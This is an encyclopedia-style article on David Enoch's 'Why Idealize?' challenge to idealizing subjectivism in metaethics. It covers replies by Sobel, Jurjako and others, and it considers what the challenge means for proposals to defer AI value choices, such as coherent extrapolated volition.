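# The "Why Idealize?" Objection to Leaving Value Choices to an Idealized Self

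## Leaving value choices to an idealized self

The "why idealize?" objection is an argument in metaethics, the part of philosophy about what makes value judgements true, if anything does. The philosopher David Enoch set it out in the journal *Ethics* in 2005. He aimed it at theories on which a person's good, or a person's reasons for acting, depend on what that person would want in better conditions, for instance if they knew all the relevant facts. He argues that defenders of these theories cannot explain why the wishes of an improved, imaginary version of someone should count for more than the real person's wishes.

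Some people who expect very powerful AI think its builders will have to give it goals, which may then shape the world permanently. So they propose *deferral*, which means leaving ultimate questions of value open until later reflection settles them or an AI can estimate what reflection would endorse. Some supporters of deferral also deny that values exist independently of what anybody cares about. They say a value is right for us if we would endorse it after enough learning and thought. Their case for deferral therefore rests on the kind of theory that Enoch attacks.

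### Computed reflection and actual reflection

Deferral can mean two different things. In the first, an AI could model human minds and work out what people would want if they had learned and thought more, without anyone actually doing so. The best-known plan of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these wishes agree and leave matters open where they differ.

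Alternatively, people might do the reflecting themselves. They would first get through the arrival of advanced AI without making any irreversible choices about the future. Then they would study and argue for a long time, perhaps generations, before deciding what to aim for. AI systems could supply facts and criticism, but living people would decide what to endorse.

If an AI computes the answer, the resulting views are hypothetical because nobody has held them, and everyone has to trust both the AI's model and its designers' idea of what counts as an improvement. Actual reflection produces views that somebody holds, but it takes place under whatever conditions exist at the time, which may include propaganda and impatience. It is also slow, which matters if waiting does harm.

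Both plans respond to the worry that the values we would choose now may be badly mistaken. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a genie that gives a person fifty years to supply a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce literally, throughout the universe, forever. If the principle were that pleasure is the only good, the genie would fill space with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running one blissful experience on a loop. Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that ancient Greeks with a superintelligence might have told it to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. People today can't be sure that their own values are free of equally serious mistakes.

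### Subjectivism, realism and the word "because"

If choosing now risks a mistake, there has to be something to be mistaken about, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

*Realism* is the view that some things are valuable regardless of anyone's actual or idealized attitudes. A realist can hold that future agony is bad even for a creature that would remain indifferent to it after any amount of thought. *Subjectivism* is the view that things are valuable for a person because of that person's attitudes, such as desires, preferences and commitments. A subjectivist has to concede that future agony is not bad for such a creature.

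Few subjectivists let every passing want count. Most of them *idealize*: they replace the person's actual attitudes with those the person would have under improved conditions. The resulting view, *idealizing subjectivism*, fits a single schema:

> X is valuable for A if and only if, and because, A would favour X under conditions C.

Here A is a person, X is anything A might care about, and C stands for the improvements, which theorists variously take to be full information, vivid imagination, freedom from errors of reasoning, or a long and calm period of reflection. The words "for A" mean that if two people would favour different things under C, then different things are valuable for each of them, and neither need be mistaken.

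"If and only if" means only that two facts always go together, which a realist could accept. Suppose that value exists independently of our attitudes and that anyone with full information would recognize it. Idealized people would then favour exactly the valuable things, but their favouring would not make those things valuable. Similarly, a patient has measles if and only if a perfect diagnostician would diagnose measles, but nobody has measles because of what a diagnostician would say. An election winner, by contrast, wins because of the votes. The claim that things are valuable because idealized people would favour them gives idealized attitudes the same role as the votes. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) states the point for well-being, saying that the right sort of desire grounds the truth about what is good for a person and does not merely track it.

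### From actual wants to informed ones

The simplest subjectivism has no conditions C and holds that what is good for people is what they want. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who signs as crazy88 give a standard counterexample in which someone wants to drink from a glass that they think contains water but that actually contains bleach. Wanting the drink does not make it good for them. A subjectivist can get the right answer by asking instead what the person would want if they knew what was in the glass.

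The bleach case is easy, though, because the drinker wanted water all along and was only wrong about how to get it. The new information corrects the means and leaves the end alone. In an example from Sobel that goes a little further, a person with no desire for pineapple would love the taste on trying it, and would presumably benefit from eating some. Here experience would create a new want instead of correcting how the person pursues an existing one. Supporters of deferral need much larger changes than this, since they hope that reflection will improve people's ultimate ends.

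Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1874) had already gone somewhat beyond correcting mistakes about means. It defined a man's good on the whole as what he would *now* desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and could fully imagine them. Sidgwick had started from the view, which he attributed to Hobbes, that a man's good is whatever he desires. He rejected it because a man may be disappointed when he gets what he desired, so desire is a guide only to apparent good. He also rejected the view that a choice is good if the chooser never regrets it, because some conduct corrupts the desires by which a person would later judge it, and a man can live out his days as a "contented pig" without regret.

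Later writers often cite this formula as the origin of the approach, but Sidgwick was lukewarm about it. He called it an intelligible and admissible reading of "good", and noted that it involves only facts, some of them hypothetical, and no value judgements. He thought common sense fits better with a different reading, on which my good is what I would desire if my desires were in harmony with reason. That reading includes a command of reason, and a subjectivist would have to explain where the command comes from.

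John Rawls took up the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that a person's good is the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection, knowing the relevant facts about what carrying it out would be like. Facts and formal rules do not always determine which plan to choose. The reference entry *Deliberative rationality* (2014) retells his example of a traveller who wants to study a kind of art that can be studied equally well in Paris or Rome. The traveller would also like to see Christendom's most famous church and its most famous museum, but each city has only one of them. The principles of rational choice eventually give no further guidance, and the traveller has to weigh the options and choose. Rawls called the capacity for such choices deliberative rationality.

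Richard Brandt tried to keep values out of the idealizing procedure. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person vividly brings to mind all the relevant available information, with no evaluative prompting.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) changed the question that the idealized person answers. His example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, history and surroundings, and who reasons faultlessly about means and ends. Lonnie-Plus says what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's situation, rather than what he wants for himself. His answer is clear fluids.

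Some theories appeal to what an idealized self would advise, rather than what it would want for itself, because the two can differ. Muehlhauser and crazy88 give the example of a person who wants to see a film and should look up the times. A fully informed version of that person already knows the times and has no wish to look them up, but would still advise the uninformed one to do so. Connie Rosati called theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" theories. Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article that, on such a theory, asking what is good for me means asking what my fully informed self would have me pursue. Philosophers still debate Railton's version, and Zhuang (2025) contends in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that it can hardly achieve all of its goals.

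Railton only partly fits the schema, since he accepted its "if and only if" but rejected its "because". He wrote that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would take these facts into account, and his wish is a consequence of them. Railton compared this to radioactive decay. An ideally informed person might put the chance of a certain rate of decay at one in five, but the laws of physics, rather than that person's opinion, make it one in five. Railton called his position moral realism. Even so, the facts he had in mind include Lonnie's own tastes, so some of them depend on Lonnie's attitudes, and Sobel lists Railton among those who have developed or endorsed subjective accounts of well-being.

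Most of this work concerns what is good for one person. Sidgwick set aside what a man desires benevolently for others. Railton granted that some people might have an interest in things the rest of us find repulsive, and accepted that such things are good for them and morally bad. But people who want to settle the future of humanity need an account of what to do when the idealized selves of billions of people may disagree. Arbital openly extends the approach to morality, treating "What is right?" as a question about what an idealized version of oneself would want.

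### The argument for deferral

With idealizing subjectivism in place, the case for postponing value choices is short.

1. The right values for us are those our idealized selves would endorse.
2. We do not know what those values are.
3. Waiting and reflecting, or having an AI extrapolate our wishes, brings us closer to them than choosing now would.
4. The gain from getting closer exceeds the cost of waiting.

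So we should postpone the choice.

Anyone who accepts premise 1 will find premise 2 hard to dispute. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that every moral theory proposed so far has faced counterexamples, and that even one person's preferences contradict one another. Yudkowsky supports premise 3 with the history of moral change. Buses were racially segregated within living memory, and he suspects that some practice common today will look as bad to people who have thought for longer. The genie example supports premise 4, because a bad choice that nobody can revise does permanent damage, while a delay, if it works, is temporary.

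The argument depends most on premise 1, which supplies the target that, according to premise 3, we can approach. Most objections also target premise 1. Enoch argues that subjectivists have no good reason to prefer idealized attitudes to actual ones, because improving a judge makes sense when the judge is tracking a value that exists independently, but not when the judge's attitude constitutes the value. Philosophers who give authority to people's actual attitudes, or to lightly corrected ones, also reject premise 1. Their view weakens premise 2 as well, because people know their present attitudes better than those of a hypothetical successor.

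Other critics say that premise 1 commits the *conditional fallacy* in how it defines the right values. This is the mistake of defining a fact by what would be true under some condition, when meeting that condition would change the fact. The film-goer who no longer needs the film times is a mild case. One informed mind also might not be able to compare all the lives a person could lead, in which case there may be no single set of endorsed values for premise 1 to refer to.

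Different choices of conditions C might also lead to different values, either because the idealizing procedure differs or because the person learns the same facts in a different order. This threatens premise 1, which assumes that idealization leads to a single set of values. It also threatens premise 3, since "closer" means little if there are many such sets and no reason to prefer any of them.

Some defenders of deferral would rather revise premise 1 than defend it. A realist can say that our idealized selves would be good at detecting the right values, and keep the other premises. Muehlhauser and crazy88 similarly read CEV as a way for an AI to find out what is valuable for people, not as a definition of it.

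Premise 4 falls mostly outside metaethics. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how long the wait would be, what people would suffer or lose in the meantime, and whether someone less patient could make the choice first.

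## Enoch's challenge to idealization

Enoch's article *Why Idealize?* (2005) attacks premise 1 of the argument for deferral, the claim that the right values for us are those our idealized selves would endorse. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealized people's attitudes would match what is valuable in every case. He asks why someone who thinks that attitudes *make* things valuable would give that role to idealized attitudes rather than to the attitudes people actually have.

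Enoch targets *response-dependence* theories, on which a thing has some property because of how people respond, or would respond, to it. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a later reply to Sobel, he points out that philosophers who favour such theories of normative facts (facts about what people ought to do or have reason to do) rarely let all of our actual responses count, and instead privilege some over others. Idealizing subjectivism is the most widely defended theory of this type. Enoch thinks his objection works equally well against theories of a person's good, their reasons for acting, or morality.

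The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Idealizing subjectivists say that things are valuable for people because of the attitudes those people would have under improved conditions.
2. Anyone who replaces actual attitudes with idealized ones needs a reason for doing so.
3. The obvious reason is that improved conditions make people better at detecting what is valuable. Only someone who thinks that value exists independently of the attitudes can give this reason.
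4. Idealized attitudes also yield more plausible verdicts than actual ones. But this is not a good enough reason by itself, because the concerns that lead people to subjectivism favour actual attitudes.
5. People ordinarily trust informed judgements about value more than ignorant ones. But they do so because they implicitly believe in independent values, and subjectivists think that belief is false.
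6. Nobody has offered a better reason.

It follows that subjectivists have no good reason to idealize, with an exception for those who want to revise ordinary thinking about value.

Step 6 depends on a survey of the literature, so the argument is a challenge and not a proof. Enoch goes through the reasons he can find on the subjectivist's behalf, rejects them, and invites subjectivists to offer another. Sobel answers that idealization gives people an accurate picture of what they are choosing between.

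### The watch

Suppose you look at your watch to find out the time. The time does not depend on what the watch shows, and a weak battery can make the reading wrong, so you have a reason to make sure the battery has enough charge. Enoch makes the same point about judging by eye which of two things is taller. The judgement can be wrong, for instance because one of them is closer, so you have a reason to find a better place to look from.

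If the watch determined the time, a reading of ten past four would *make* it ten past four, and even a watch with a dying battery could never be wrong. You might have some other reason to charge it, but charging it wouldn't make it more accurate. Official time is similar. Governments set it by decree, so a better-informed minister might choose a more convenient time zone but could not choose a more accurate one.

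The contrast goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods value piety because it is good, or whether it is good because they value it. Walden (2015) explains in *The Euthyphro Dilemma* that we can ask the same question about any property, any attitude and any group of individuals. The gods' wisdom matters a great deal if they are detecting that piety is good, but it cannot make them any better at getting the answer right if piety is good because they value it.

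A perfect match between attitudes and values is consistent with either answer, as it was with the diagnostician and the measles. Enoch describes "tracking internalism", the view that nobody can have a reason to do something without being motivated to do it, because people's motivations necessarily track independent truths about their reasons. The motivations don't create those truths, so the view differs from subjectivism, though it sounds similar. Someone who held it could idealize for the same reason people charge watches. Most idealizing theorists don't hold it, because they think the idealized attitude constitutes the value.

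These theorists might still call ideal conditions "more reliable", but they would need to say what people in those conditions are more reliable at. If informed people are better at spotting what is valuable, then it was valuable before anyone spotted it, which is realism. If they are better at spotting what informed people would favour, that is true but trivial. Drunk people are just as good at revealing what people favour when drunk, and nobody treats this as a reason to define value by drunken preferences.

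In *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2024) replies that it can make sense to improve the position of the person judging even where responses constitute the facts. He uses colour as an example. Suppose that being red consists in tending to look red to people with normal eyesight in normal light. Someone who sees a car under orange light should withhold judgement about its colour until she sees it in normal light, where her experience will settle the matter. She improves her position to find out what colour the car is, and she need not believe that colours are independent of how things look.

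This seems right, but it assumes that responses in normal light determine an object's colour, and explains why someone who accepts this should seek out normal light. Enoch asks why those responses should determine the colour in the first place, when people also have responses under orange light. For colour, Jurjako answers that science forces us to revise our ordinary beliefs, and that his account revises them as little as possible. Enoch treats such revisionary answers as an exception to his argument.

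### The appeal to better verdicts

A subjectivist could stop appealing to reliability and say instead that idealized theories get more cases right. In a well-known example from Bernard Williams, who held that people's reasons depend on their motivations, a man wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that his glass contains petrol. He wants to drink what is in the glass but has no reason to. Conversely, a person with a bad tooth and a dread of dentists may have no desire to go to the dentist but still have a good reason to go.

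A theory that counts all actual attitudes and nothing else gives the wrong answer in both cases. It also implies that people can't be wrong about value. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) raises this objection to the view that an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. On that view, nobody's moral attitudes could be mistaken, so moral progress would be impossible and reflection would be pointless.

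If they knew the facts and imagined them vividly, the petrol drinker would put down the glass and the patient would probably make an appointment. A theory based on these idealized desires therefore has better *extensional adequacy* than one based on actual desires, meaning that it better matches the verdicts we confidently accept in particular cases. Enoch argues that this isn't enough to justify idealizing.

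Enoch first answers that many different theories could give the same verdicts. Even a bare list of the correct verdicts would get every case right, but it would explain nothing. So a theory needs something in its favour besides its verdicts. If subjectivists idealize only because doing so improves the verdicts, the move is ad hoc, because they have adjusted the theory to produce answers they wanted on other grounds.

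This can't be the whole answer, since people in every field replace theories that give bad results with similar ones that give better results. Enoch accepts this. He says that if the concerns behind subjectivism were neutral between actual and idealized attitudes, better verdicts would be reason enough to idealize. Someone convinced only that value depends on attitudes *of some sort* could try different sorts and keep the one that worked.

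But he thinks the concerns are not neutral. Williams started from the thought that a person's reasons must be able to explain what that person does, and the people whose behaviour needs explaining are actual people. Railton started from the thought that what is good for me must suit or engage me. This too is about me as I am, and my ideal advisor may be a very different person. Both thoughts are versions of *internalism*, the demand that a person's reasons or good connect with what can move that person. Enoch suspects that no subjectivist would idealize if a theory of actual attitudes gave the right verdicts. He thinks subjectivists begin with actual attitudes, run into trouble with cases like the petrol one, and idealize to fix the theory.

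Sobel notes that, by Enoch's own account, subjectivists would have a perfectly acceptable reason to idealize if this step failed, so it matters why people become subjectivists.

Some of the reasons for accepting subjectivism do seem to favour actual attitudes. One is that it explains why people in the same situation can have different reasons to act. *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako 2026) repeats an example from Mark Schroeder in which the dancing at a party gives Ronny a reason to go, because he wants to dance, but gives Bradley none, because he doesn't. Jurjako also finds it natural to say that a man's care for his mother gives him a reason to phone her when she expects a call, and adds that he might have no such reason if she had always treated him badly. Jurjako prefers an idealized theory, but in both examples the attitudes that explain the reasons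 are ones people already have.

Other reasons for subjectivism look neutral between actual and idealized attitudes. Many philosophers are drawn to subjectivism because they doubt there are facts about value that no science could describe, or because they don't see how evolved, limited minds could know such facts. What a person would want if they knew what was in the glass is a psychological fact, though a hypothetical one. It may be harder to discover than what they want now, but it is no more mysterious. Somebody who became a subjectivist to avoid mysterious facts therefore has no obvious reason to start with actual attitudes. Enoch's step is more persuasive against subjectivists who care mainly about internalism, though Sobel denies that internalism favours actual attitudes.

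Some subjectivists stay with actual desires but count only certain ones, such as desires for things wanted for their own sake, or the desires a person identifies with most strongly. Enoch says that these philosophers aren't strictly idealizing, but that they too must explain why some desires count and others don't. So the only subjectivists who avoid his challenge are those who count every actual desire, including the desire to drink the petrol.

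### The appeal to ordinary practice, and the Ideal Prophet

A more respectable approach takes the idealized conditions from the way people already justify their value judgements, rather than inventing them. Someone who is unsure whether they would like living in another country might visit it, talk to people who have moved there and try to imagine an ordinary week. If they change their mind as a result, they usually trust the new opinion more than the old one. People also take advice and admit afterwards that they were wrong about what they had reason to do. The philosopher David Lewis defined values by what we would be disposed to value under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, and he appealed to practices like these to support his definition.

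Enoch agrees that people reason like this but denies that it helps the subjectivist. He argues by analogy with an invented theory of religious duty, the Ideal Prophet theory:

> An action is a religious duty if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense it as a duty.

The theory's defenders don't believe in God or anything else supernatural. They can say in ordinary psychological terms what it is for a prophet to sense something as a duty, and which conditions count as ideal. Suppose the religion's followers most trust prophets who have been fasting in solitude.

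The theorists might defend the requirement that prophets fast by saying that followers of the religion actually decide what their duties are this way, so the theory merely copies an existing practice. This reply fails because the followers prefer prophets who have fasted on the grounds that fasting helps a prophet hear God. The theorists think there is no God to hear, so they can't give that reason, and the mere fact that the followers have this practice doesn't supply another. Enoch calls the inference from the practice to the requirement a non sequitur.

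Enoch thinks the appeal to ordinary ways of justifying value judgements fails in the same way. People trust a well-informed judgement because they believe, perhaps without ever putting it into words, that knowing more helps them see what is really valuable. Even if this belief is false, it explains the practice better than the theory that value consists in informed attitudes. A subjectivist who rejects the belief therefore can't appeal to the practice that depends on it.

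The analogy depends on the claim that ordinary talk about value is committed to realism in the way that religion is committed to God. Jurjako disputes this claim with survey evidence. He cites a 2013 study by Jennifer Wright, Piper Grandjean and Cullen McWhite, in which around 60% of participants classed stem cell research, assisted suicide and first-trimester abortion as moral issues. Most participants nevertheless thought that disagreement about these issues is a matter of personal opinion. They took a more objective view of some other acts, citing harm or justice as the reason. Wright and her colleagues concluded that people are neither consistently objectivist nor consistently non-objectivist.

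Enoch anticipated such evidence. He says in a footnote that many sophomores will profess some form of relativism, but that this has very little weight, because what matters is what people's practices commit them to, and people may describe their own practices badly. Jurjako finds this puzzling, since Enoch had explained the religious practice by what its followers believe. If the followers all said that they would continue in the same way without God, that would seem to have some weight.

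Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, sides with Enoch on the surveys. They mostly concern whether morality is objective, which is several steps away from realism about reasons of every kind. Using them also means taking a side in a long dispute about whether questionnaires can reveal what a concept involves. These seem like good grounds for caution. The surveys make it harder to assume that everyone is a realist at heart, but they don't show what people rely on when they trust an informed judgement over an ignorant one.

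Jurjako also gives an example that doesn't depend on surveys. Few people think jokes are funny independently of whether they amuse anyone, yet people correct their reactions to jokes. The philosopher Crispin Wright imagines a politician's witty reply to a heckler that seems funny only to those who misheard the heckler's question, because the joke depends on an ambiguity that wasn't in the question. Informed amusement counts for more here than uninformed amusement, and nobody needs to believe in independent facts about what is funny. So people can have a practice of deferring to informed responses without being implicit realists, and Enoch would have to explain why value is different.

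This weakens step 5, but it doesn't give the subjectivist a reason to idealize. Enoch says his challenge applies to response-dependence theories of any subject, so he would ask why informed amusement counts for more. Jurjako answers that we idealize to avoid error, in comedy as elsewhere. But any standard other than a person's present reaction makes error possible. If jokes were funny when they would amuse us drunk, sober people could be wrong about them. The possibility of error shows that present reactions can't be the whole standard, but it doesn't explain why the standard should be better-informed reactions and not merely different ones.

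### The dilemma, and an older objection

These arguments leave the subjectivist with two unattractive options. One is to count actual attitudes. This fits people's reasons for being subjectivists, at least if Enoch is right about those reasons, but it implies that the man has reason to drink the petrol. The other is to count idealized attitudes, which gives much better verdicts. But the best explanation of why those verdicts are better is that informed people are detecting something independent of their attitudes, and anyone who accepts this explanation is no longer a subjectivist.

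Not everyone thinks subjectivism needs idealization. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues for a simpler kind of subjectivism than Jurjako's. But Enoch takes it as obvious that a theory which counts every actual desire equally is hopeless. So do most of the subjectivists he is arguing with, which is why they idealize.

Sobel names Arthur Ripstein, Hallvard Lillehammer and Elijah Millgram among the critics who made similar complaints before 2005. They found it hard to see how a subjectivist could justify one idealization over another without assuming independent facts about value. On their view, a subjectivist may have a good reason to idealize *somehow*, but gets stuck when deciding whether the idealized person should have full information, a vivid imagination, a calm temper or all of these. Enoch makes the more radical claim that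 the subjectivist has no reason to idealize people's actual attitudes at all.

The two objections call for different replies. A subjectivist could answer Enoch by showing that something is wrong with desires based on ignorance, and still be unable to say exactly how much information is enough. A subjectivist who found a uniquely natural set of ideal conditions would answer the older complaint, but Enoch could still ask why attitudes formed under those conditions determine what is valuable for someone who will never be in them.

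### What Enoch concedes

Enoch's stated conclusion is narrower than the dilemma suggests. He says that only revisionary response-dependence theories are likely to be able to justify their idealization in a way that isn't objectionably ad hoc.

A revisionary theorist aims to revise what people ordinarily mean when they call something valuable, rather than describe it. Such a theorist can agree with Enoch that ordinary thinking is full of realist assumptions, argue that they are false, and propose a replacement that keeps as much of the practice as possible. People currently trust informed judgements over ignorant ones, so the replacement should let them continue. The idealization then serves to preserve a useful practice after its original justification has gone. The Ideal Prophet theorists could do the same if they said openly that they wanted to keep the religion's way of life going without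 God.

Enoch says only that revisionary theorists are in better shape here, not that they have succeeded. They must first show that something is wrong with realism. He also doesn't let them justify idealization the way we justify charging a watch, which helps it track the time. Like other subjectivists, they can't say that ideal conditions help us track independent values, because they don't believe in such values.

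Sobel points out that many of the best-known idealizing theorists, including Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton, offered their theories as revisionary. If he is right, the exception to Enoch's conclusion covers much of the field.

Colour is the usual test case for whether revision can work. Colour looks to most people like a built-in feature of objects, but it is hard to identify each colour with a physical property of surfaces, because quite different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same experience of colour, and hues form a circle while wavelengths form a line. Jurjako infers that we have good grounds for redefining colours by how things look in normal conditions, and that we could revise our ideas about reasons in much the same way. Tanyi doubts that the cases are alike. Colour scientists have the authority of hard evidence and can specify normal conditions fairly easily, while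 philosophers still argue about what "rational" means. People also gave up the idea of built-in colours without much of a struggle. If they are more deeply attached to the idea that reasons have authority over us whatever we want, a theory that removes this authority may have abolished reasons rather than revised our view of them.

Enoch also allows that having no reason to idealize may not be a fatal flaw in a theory, because the theory's other advantages might outweigh it, particularly if its rivals have worse problems. Realists have to explain what independent values are and how anyone knows about them, so a philosopher could accept every step of Enoch's argument and still think idealizing subjectivism is the best theory available.

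His other concession concerns Rawls's theory of justice rather than his account of a person's good. Rawls held that the principles of justice are those that people would choose in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that prevents them from knowing their own class, talents or plans in life. This choice is heavily idealized, although the idealization takes information away. If asked why the choices of such strange people should matter to us, Rawls could answer that the conditions are fair, because people who don't know whether they are rich or poor can't rig the principles in their own favour.

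Enoch accepts this answer. Fairness is a normative notion, and it provides a reason for choosing these conditions over others. Rawls can use it because he was explaining justice, not everything normative at once. A philosopher who says that *all* value comes from idealized attitudes cannot rely on any such notion. If they justify the idealization by saying that it is fair or wise, their own theory implies that the value of fairness or wisdom comes from what idealized people would favour, which is the standard they were trying to justify.

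### What the challenge does to premise 1

Supporters of deferral often say that we may be badly wrong about values today, and that people who had learned and thought more would be less likely to be wrong. A realist can say this without difficulty, and for a realist premise 1 depends on the evidence that reflection makes people better at detecting values. But many supporters of deferral don't believe in independent values, and Enoch's argument is about them. It removes the most natural reason for believing their version of premise 1, though it doesn't show that the premise is false.

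Suppose Enoch is right and proponents of leaving value choices to an idealized self have no other reason to prefer idealized attitudes. If they remain subjectivists, their premise 1 should refer to actual attitudes. Premise 2, that we don't know what the right values are, then becomes weaker, because people know their present attitudes fairly well. The change does more damage to premise 3, that waiting and reflecting would bring us closer to the right values. If people's attitudes at any given time determine what is valuable for them at that time, a century of reflection might change their values but could not correct them.

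They would still have some reason to wait, because even people whose ends never change need to find out how to achieve them, just as the man with the petrol needed to find out what was in his glass. This supports postponing decisions about means, but not postponing decisions about ultimate ends, which is the more ambitious part of deferral.

Some supporters of idealization could claim Enoch's exemption for revisionary theories, since they care about what powerful AI should aim for and may not mind if their definition of "right values" departs from ordinary usage. They would need to argue against realism, as any revisionist must, and stay fairly close to the practice they claim to preserve. People ordinarily trust someone who has tried both of two options over someone who has tried neither. But they have no comparable habit of trusting what a person would think after a thousand years of study,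 or what humanity would want if it had grown up further together, as CEV proposes. The less the imagined self resembles anyone whose advice we have taken, the less existing practice justifies listening to it.

Others might follow Rawls. Billions of people disagree about values, and those who happen to be powerful or well informed when advanced AI arrives have no special right to decide for everyone else. So it might be fair to give everyone the same information and time to think, and then act on what they would agree about. That would answer Enoch's question, but the procedure's designers would have started from the value of fairness before finding out whether anyone's idealized self endorsed it, whereas premise 1 says that the right values come from idealized endorsement.

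## Replies that accurate information justifies idealizing

Four years after *Why Idealize?*, Sobel took up Enoch's invitation to offer a better reason for idealizing. His reason depends on what a desire is *for*. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. She wants the marriage she imagines, which she can't have. She wouldn't want the marriage she could actually have if she knew what it was like.

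Sobel thinks subjectivism itself gives subjectivists the reason to idealize. If people's desires determine what is good for them, then whether something benefits a person depends on whether they want that thing, rather than something else they have mistaken for it. So a subjectivist needs a way to tell wanting the thing from wanting what they mistake it for. Sobel proposes that people really want a thing if they would want it while knowing exactly what it would be like, including how it would feel. He finds the same requirement in Sidgwick, who asked for a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what the person would be getting.

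Sobel grants that in ordinary speech the woman does want to marry her sweetheart. But he says informed desires are more truly desires for their objects, in the sense that they respond to what those objects are really like. This gives a subjectivist a reason to treat informed desires as a special group, whether or not they match anyone's intuitions about what benefits people.

He also doubts Enoch's claim that subjectivists idealize to get verdicts they already accept. Critics of full-information theories often complain that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, and anyone trying to rig a theory would surely choose conditions with more predictable results. This is a good point against deliberate rigging, but philosophers may still have begun to idealize because of a few cases with obvious results, like the glass of petrol.

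### The ice cream test

Arthur Ripstein, a critic who preceded Enoch, argued that we can choose among the many possible sets of conditions only by looking at their results, and that this requires an independent standard. Sobel's counterexample is a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best.

The tester might ask the taster to cleanse their palate between flavours, and check that they are equally hungry for each one. She might also vary the order, in case traces of toothpaste spoil the first sample. These precautions help the taster find out what eating each flavour is really like for them. The tester can know that toothpaste makes strawberry ice cream taste wrong without having a view about whether strawberry ought to win. She can also run the test double-blind, so that nobody can steer it towards a result they want.

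Sobel accepts that these precautions, like charging Enoch's watch, help to get an independent fact right, but that fact is what the ice cream tastes like, not which flavour is best or which one the taster should prefer. The taster first finds out what the flavours are like, and then likes some more than others. People can be wrong at the first stage, so it is worth improving. The liking at the second stage is what makes one flavour better for that person, and the tester doesn't try to correct it.

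Sobel uses the test to show, successfully, that a procedure can be principled without being rigged. He doesn't offer it as evidence that subjectivism is true, and he admits that subjectivism is more contentious outside matters of taste.

The test less clearly shows information properly changing people's ends. An anonymous referee suggested to Sobel that the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, in which case the test supplies only the means. Donald Hubin, who gives authority only to people's actual intrinsic desires, could accept this reading. Sobel replies that Enoch can't use it, because Enoch thinks Hubin's view faces the same challenge as idealizing views. The marriage seems a better example. People usually want to marry a particular person, not just whoever would make them happy. If the woman stopped wanting the marriage once she knew what it would be like, information would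 have changed something she wanted for its own sake.

### Whether accuracy gives a desire authority

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch replies that Sobel has not answered the objection. If the question is why some of people's responses should count for more than others, Sobel still has something to explain. The woman's informed and uninformed attitudes to the marriage are both hers, or would be. Someone could accept that the informed attitude is more truly about the marriage and still ask why that should give it authority over her good.

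Derek Parfit, a realist who agreed with Enoch about idealization, put pressure on the same point in *On What Matters* (2011). Tanyi and Jurjako both discuss his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Idealizing subjectivists say that our reasons depend on what we would want if we knew and had rationally considered the relevant facts.
2. Everybody agrees that before an important decision we should try to learn more about the possible outcomes.
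3. This makes sense only if the outcomes have features that give us reasons to want them or to avoid them.
4. Subjectivists deny that features of outcomes give us reasons in this way, so they have undermined their own grounds for caring about informed desires.

Jurjako answers by amending the third step to say that the features of an outcome can give people reasons *because of* what those people care about. The taste of pineapple gives someone a reason to eat it if they would love the taste, but not if they would hate it. Either way, they have to know how pineapple tastes to tell whether they have that reason, so learning about outcomes makes sense even if no outcome is valuable independently of anyone's attitudes.

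This answer fits Sobel's rationale well, and together they seem to meet the charge that subjectivists can't consistently idealize. They wouldn't persuade someone who doubts that desires have any authority. But Enoch's complaint was about whether people who already accept subjectivism have a reason to prefer informed desires. Such people think desires matter, and a desire is always for something. Giving the woman a miserable marriage doesn't give her what she wanted, and a subjectivist can say so without appealing to independent values.

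### Whether subjectivists must start from actual desires

So far Sobel has accepted that the burden of proof is on the idealizer. But he also disputes Enoch's reason for putting it there, that the concerns behind subjectivism favour actual desires. He calls this claim audacious because Railton and Williams, the two philosophers Enoch uses to support it, both give authority to informed desires. Enoch has to say that they misjudged what their own starting points required.

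Railton started from the idea that a person's good must not be something they would be indifferent to. Sobel points out that things a person doesn't yet want can meet this condition. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream, but would love it, has no reason to feel alienated from it. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be very odd for them to refuse to ask on the grounds that any desire formed on local advice would seem alien.

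Williams required that a person's reasons be *capable* of motivating them. If reasons had to motivate people as they actually are, nobody could fail to be moved by a reason they had, and Williams wanted to allow for that failure. He therefore needed to link reasons to what would move the person after sound deliberation, and idealized desires provide that link.

Sobel then uses the point about alienation against Enoch. The starting position Enoch assigns to subjectivists counts every actual desire, including those the person would disown. An addict may hate the craving for the next dose, and a theory that counts this craving toward the addict's good hardly ties that good more closely to the addict. Connie Rosati had proposed counting what people would want under conditions they themselves find authoritative, at least when they are sober and aware. Sobel doesn't accept her proposal, but he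 thinks it prevents alienation better than counting every desire does.

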